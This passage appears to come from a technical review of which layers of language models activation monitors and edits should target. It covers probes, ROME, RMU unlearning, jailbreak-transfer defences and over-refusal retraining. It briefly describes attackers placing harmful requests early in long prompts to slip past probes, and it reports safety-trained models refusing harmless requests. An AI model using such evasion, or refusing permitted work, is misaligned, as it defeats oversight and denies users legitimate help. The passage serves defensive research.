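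Some newer designs may limit which layers a monitor can read. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all but the last 128 prompt tokens skip the upper 20 of the model's 40 layers, so a probe on the earlier prompt tokens can read only the lower half. Judging by the ordinary models above, this could matter a lot or hardly at all. The best layers in Oldfield and colleagues' sweeps were 38% and 43% of the way through the model, within the half that a probe could still read, while the median choices in Tsatsos's tests were in the upper half, between 56% and 85%.

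Long prompts are the main concern. If an attacker puts a harmful request at the start of a large code file, as in some of Kramár and colleagues' tests, the request itself never reaches the upper layers. A monitor could still read those layers at the last 128 prompt tokens and throughout the reply, where signs of the request may reappear. Because DeepSeek trained the model with this split, the model may also have learned to recognize harm in lower layers than it otherwise would. Training probes at each depth of such a model would show whether it did.

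## Changing a model by editing chosen layers

A monitor can use any layer where a property is readable, but an edit has to change something the model uses and leave everything else alone. Localization, which means finding the layers responsible for a behaviour, has turned out to be an unreliable way to predict where an edit will work best.

### Where a fact is stored and where an edit works

After using causal tracing to locate facts in GPT models, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME, which changes one fact by altering one MLP. Suppose the aim is to make a model place the Colosseum in Paris. ROME adds a single term to the MLP's second matrix $W$:

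$$W' = W + u v^\top, \qquad W'h = Wh + u\,(v \cdot h)$$

Here $h$ is the MLP's inner activation. The vector $v$ matches the activation at the last token of "Colosseum", and $u$ pushes the output towards "Paris". For unrelated names, $v \cdot h$ should be close to zero, so the edit should barely affect them. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers by default (21% of the way through), because causal tracing showed large average effects around that layer.

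An average across facts can hide differences between them. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. Tracing located many of them in other layers, such as 1–3 (4–11% depth) or 16–20 (57–71% depth). If tracing is a good guide to editing, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

To test this, they edited each fact at nine different layers and scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in probability it achieved:

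$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{Paris}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{Paris})}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%.

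ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation in its scores probably comes from failures at layer 28, and tracing had little left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

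Their explanation is that the residual stream is a sum, so a large enough vector pointing towards "Paris" can outweigh "Rome" wherever it enters. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This surprised them because earlier work had reported that swapping layers does great damage. It is less surprising now that Lad and colleagues have shown how well models tolerate swaps in the middle layers, and Hochman and colleagues have found alternative sets of layers that can retrieve the same fact.

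Tracing did help identify which token to edit. It pointed to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. But always editing an early-to-middle MLP worked better than using the tracing result for each fact to choose the layer.

### Scrambling a subject at a lower layer

Removing dangerous knowledge differs from changing one fact because nobody can list every fact that a model should lose. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced a multiple-choice test of such knowledge and a method for removing it without training on the test's questions. The method is now known as RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning).

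RMU trains on two sets of text, one about the subject to remove and one about anything else. On the first set it pushes the activations at one layer, $\ell$, towards a meaningless target. On the second it holds them where they were:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x^\ell_{\text{forget}} - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert x^\ell_{\text{retain}} - \tilde{x}^\ell_{\text{retain}} \rVert^2$$

The vector $u$ is random and fixed, $c$ sets its length, $\tilde{x}$ comes from the original model, and $\alpha$ balances the two aims. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) gives this form. An early version, called CUT, moved activations in a more meaningful direction, the one that separates "You are a novice at" a topic from "You are an expert at" it.

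Training changes only layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$. With $\ell = 7$, for example, it would change layers 5, 6 and 7. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) describes the altered layers as a subset of the lower ones. The original reason for changing so few layers was that it saves memory on large models and worked well enough.

The table gives accuracy in percent for the CUT version. Guessing gives 25%.

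| Model | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 |
| after removal | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 |
| Yi 34B | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 |
| after removal | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 |

The best of three older methods on the biology questions left Zephyr with a score of 45.2% and removed more of its general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score to 53.7%.

Linear probes trained to pick the right answer also scored only slightly above chance. Their scores at layer $\ell$ and above are informative about the edit's effect. The model is unchanged below layer $\ell-2$, so a low score there only means that the answer was never readable that early.

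"Removal" may overstate what RMU does. The weights above layer $\ell$ are unchanged, including those of any MLPs that store facts about the subject. RMU mostly stops those MLPs from receiving an input they can use.

*Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that a follow-up study found the method's training becomes unstable when $\ell$ is deeper in the model. That study's remedy, Adaptive RMU, scales the random target to the length of the original activation. This makes sense if activations in the stream get longer with depth, because a target that is long compared with the activations at layer 7 could be short compared with those at layer 25.

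### Aiming at the lookup

RMU is applied without first locating the knowledge in the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) did try to locate it in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, and they divided localization methods into two kinds. One kind, which includes causal tracing, identifies parts of the model that affect the final output. The other identifies parts that produce an intermediate result, such as the first appearance of a person's sport in the vector for their name. Guo and colleagues expected the first kind to favour the later components that extract a fact and turn it into an answer. Editing those would leave the fact in the residual stream, and the model might still use it to answer another kind of question.

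They studied Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, using the sports of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport at each layer and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2–7 in Gemma 7B and 2–8 in the other two. If the numbering starts at zero, that is 11–29% of the way through Gemma 7B, 7–21% through Gemma 2 and 9–28% through Llama 3.

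They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to forget every basketball player's sport, and compared the result with the result of training other parts of the model. The first column shows how often the model still completed a sentence with "basketball", and the second shows how often it still chose basketball from four options.

| Parts trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice | MMLU |
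|---|---|---|---|
| lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| parts chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| parts chosen by attribution patching (a faster approximation) | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| all MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The problem is clearest with attribution patching. After the edit, the model never completed the sentence correctly, but it still picked the right sport three times out of four when the question was asked in another form.

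The 11% score is less impressive than it looks, because a model that had lost the information would guess and score about 25%. The right answer was always basketball, so a model could score low by avoiding that word, whether or not it still represented the athlete's sport.

In a second experiment that avoids this problem, Guo and colleagues trained the models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports. Editing the lookup MLPs was the only approach that carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where it beat the others by more than 40%. Probes help explain why. A probe on the early layers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly after edits guided by causal tracing, but recovered it least often after lookup edits. Removed facts also came back less fully after lookup edits (about 20%) than after edits guided by causal tracing (up to 63%),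 although edits made without any localization were competitive.

Guo and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing, but they don't agree that localization is useless. The studies differ partly because they define success differently. Nearly every edit works on the prompt it was trained on, and the choice of layers matters more when the question is asked in a different form. The two studies also end up recommending similar depths, since ROME's default layer is 21% of the way through GPT-J, within the range where Gemma 7B looks up an athlete's sport.

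Finding the lookup with a probe requires a dataset with few possible answers, such as three sports, because a probe can't learn the thousands of possible answers to general questions. For general questions, Guo and colleagues first found the components that write the answer directly, then traced back to the MLPs that feed those components. Knowledge of how to do something dangerous would be harder still to locate, because it has no single name to trace from and no single right answer.

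### Training against attacks at half depth

For safety training, which changes behaviour rather than facts, the evidence about depth comes from sweeps in which researchers repeat the same training at different layers. Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) ran such a sweep in *AnchorRep*, a study of adversarial prompts that work on several models. They suspected that these prompts transfer because models represent harmful requests in similar ways. Their defence trains a model to represent harmful prompts differently from a second, frozen model, measuring similarity with CKA at one layer. Extra loss terms push harmful prompts towards refusal and keep ordinary replies unchanged. With the target layer at half depth, the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral 7B fell from 36% to about 1%.

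The table shows the results for Mistral at other depths. The study calculates relative depth by dividing the layer number by 32. The settings for the early layers pushed about five times harder towards refusal and protected ordinary output about five times less.

| Target layer | Early settings: harmless replies garbled | Final settings: highest attack success | Final settings: change in refusals of harmless requests (points) |
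|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (25%) | 12.2% | 2% | +52.0 |
| 12 (38%) | 13.3% | 0% | −1.6 |
| 14 (44%) | 53.3% | 8% | +10.3 |
| 15 (47%) | 96.7% | 3% | +51.1 |
| 16 (50%) | 0–1% | 2% | +4.4 |
| 17 (53%) | 3.3% | 3% | +16.2 |
| 18 (56%) | 3.3% | 1% | +50.1 |
| 20 (63%) | 4.4% | 3% | −1.6 |

With the early settings, targeting the layer just before half depth made the model unusable. With the final settings, targeting that layer didn't garble the output, but the model refused far more harmless requests.

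Wertheizer and colleagues conclude that the structure they target sits in a narrow band at mid-depth, and that earlier layers are still processing words and syntax. The results vary too much between nearby layers to support this conclusion. In the last column, layers 15 and 18 do badly, while layers 12 and 20 do as well as layer 16 or better. (Layers 12 and 20 also have identical scores on all four measures of side effects, which may be a copying error.) In Llama 3 8B, the highest attack success was 3% with layer 14 as the target, 22% with layer 15 and 2% with layer 16. Neighbouring layers hold very similar information, so unstable training seems a more likely cause of this variation than the model's structure.

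The comparison also favours half depth, because the settings were chosen for the half-depth version and other depths might need different ones. Each row is a single training run, and two runs of the half-depth defence on Llama 3 changed refusals of harmless requests by −27.5 and −7.7 points, so a gap of 20 points between layers may mean little. Depth had almost no effect on Qwen 1.5 14B, where attack success was at most 3% at every depth tested from 25% to 63%.

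The sweep varies the layer where training measures the activations. The trainable weights are LoRA adapters, which are small additions to every layer. When the researchers put adapters of the same size in only some of Llama 3's layers, 12% to 44% of attacks succeeded. Concentrating the full number of trainable weights in the middle layers preserved the defence, so the restricted versions may have failed mainly because they had fewer weights to train.

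RMU did poorly as a defence in the same study. On Mistral, 73% of attacks designed against the model itself still succeeded. RMU scrambles the model's activations on chosen subjects, and a model can still comply with many harmful requests about other subjects.

### One block or the whole stack

Training a model to resist attacks often makes it refuse harmless requests too. Zhang and colleagues describe a defence that cut attack success on Llama 3 8B to about 5%, but the model refused 76% of harmless requests that sounded risky.

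Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tried to undo this by retraining a block of layers. They chose the block by comparing last-token vectors at each layer. With $\rho_{NN}$ as the average similarity between two harmless prompts, $\rho_{MM}$ between two harmful ones and $\rho_{NM}$ between one of each, the gap at layer $l$ is

$$g(l) = \frac{\rho_{NN}(l) + \rho_{MM}(l)}{2} - \rho_{NM}(l)$$

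They chose to train the consecutive layers, about a third of the stack, where the gap between harmful and harmless requests grows fastest, rather than the layers where it is already widest. In Llama 2 7B, these were layers 12–22.

Training used 500 prompts, including 100 harmless ones that sound harmful. The researchers found that examples of refusing harmful prompts all push the weights in much the same few directions, which can drag alarming but harmless prompts towards refusal as well. They therefore removed those directions from the updates for the harmless ones:

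$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

Here $g$ is the update for one prompt and $P$ projects onto the shared refusal directions. A second loss term pushed the two kinds of prompt apart at the final layer.

The table gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that Llama 2 7B answered after different layers were trained. Layers are numbered from one. OKTest wasn't part of the training data.

| Layers trained | Relative depth | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest |
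|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 80.0% | 26.5% | 76.0% |
| 13 | 41% | 78.7% | 53.4% | 78.7% |
| 1–11 | 3–34% | 82.7% | 61.9% | 90.0% |
| 14–24 | 44–75% | 84.0% | 62.4% | 85.3% |
| 23–32 | 72–100% | 80.9% | 56.0% | 81.3% |
| 12–22 | 38–69% | 95.1% | 77.0% | 97.0% |
| 1–32 | 3–100% | 95.6% | 77.0% | 97.3% |

The layer where a difference was easiest to see was again a poor choice for an edit. Harmful prompts and harmless prompts that sound alarming looked most distinct at layer 13 in the researchers' plots, but training that layer alone did little on two of the three tests.

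Training layers 12–22 worked far better than training any other part of the stack, but no better than training every layer. It does save computation compared with full training, since it trains only about a third as many weights.

The weak result for layers 14–24 is puzzling, because that block shares nine of its eleven layers with the best one. It did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of layers 12–22, which reached 89.8% on XSTest. Layers 12 and 13 may be essential when combined with later layers. The settings may also suit one block better than the other. With only one score per block, it is hard to tell whether either explanation is right.

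Despite the poor result for layer 13, editing a single layer can be enough to reduce over-refusal if the method is different. ACTOR, an earlier technique that fine-tunes one layer to suppress the activations behind refusals, reached 93.3% on XSTest and 74.9% on OR-Bench-Hard in the same comparison.

Steering adds a direction to the stream while the model runs, without changing the weights, and it also requires choosing which layers to change. SCANS, a steering method against over-refusal, uses layers 10–20 in models of about 7 billion parameters. In Llama 2 7B, Chen, Hao and colleagues found that it raised the share of XSTest requests answered from 80% to 95%. In Gemma 7B, steering the same layers lowered the share from 70% to 56%. Gemma has 28 layers, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew fastest at layers 15–23, so a range that works in one model may miss the right layers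 in another.

### What an early edit reaches

A change to the stream after layer $k$ passes through every layer above it. For a small change $\delta_k$, the effect at the end of the stack is roughly

$$\delta_L \approx (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1}) \cdots (I + J_{k+1})\,\delta_k$$

where $J_l$ describes how layer $l$'s output responds to small changes in its input, and $I$ passes the change along unaltered. In a 32-layer model, a change after layer 6 goes through 26 more layers, each of which can amplify it, cancel it or turn it into something else. A change after layer 26 goes through six.

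This is why an early edit can remove a fact at its source. If the name's vector never acquires "basketball", no later head can extract it, however the question is phrased. A late edit blocks one way of expressing the fact and may leave others open. But a mistake in an early edit can also do more damage, because slightly distorting the vector for a common word affects every computation that uses the word, including those at later tokens.

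Early layers also carry less information about context. RMU has to scramble the model's representations of text about weapons but not of ordinary biology, and at a lower layer much of the information is about vocabulary, which the two share. The lack of context would explain why making a model forget an athlete's sport works well at 7–29% depth, while the work on over-refusal favours the middle layers.

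Early edits don't have to be destructive, though. When Guo and colleagues edited the lookup MLPs, similar facts outside the edited set were damaged slightly less than with other approaches. Training layers 1–11 of Llama 2 lowered its MMLU score only from 46.8% to 46.6%. Damage depends on how large the change is and how selectively it acts, as well as on depth. ROME's term $u\,(v \cdot h)$ stays close to zero for most text, so ROME can add it to an early layer without doing much harm.

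Hochman and colleagues' results suggest that deeper layers can retrieve the same fact as early layers, so an edit that clears the early lookup may leave a second copy.

### Would a separate table make removal easier?

In a model with Engram tables, developers would have less need to search for the right layer. To remove what the table stores about a particular compound, they could use the tokens in its name to calculate which rows to clear. This would require no training and would leave every layer's weights unchanged.

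Clearing rows would also remove some of the information retrieved for unrelated phrases that share them. The loss should usually be small, because a phrase that shares one of its eight rows for a given pattern length would lose only about an eighth of what it retrieves for that length.

Coverage is a bigger problem, because a synonym, a misspelling or a translation has different tokens and therefore different rows. The rest of the model also stores facts, especially well-known ones. And a table of short token patterns is much better suited to storing who wrote an obscure novel than to storing a procedure with many steps.

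The table experiments described earlier emptied or coarsened every row at once, so they can't show how selective removal would work. A direct test would be to clear the rows for a few hundred names, then ask the model about those names in several spellings and languages, and about other names that share rows with them. It would be best to start with obscure names, because the deployed tables contribute most for those.
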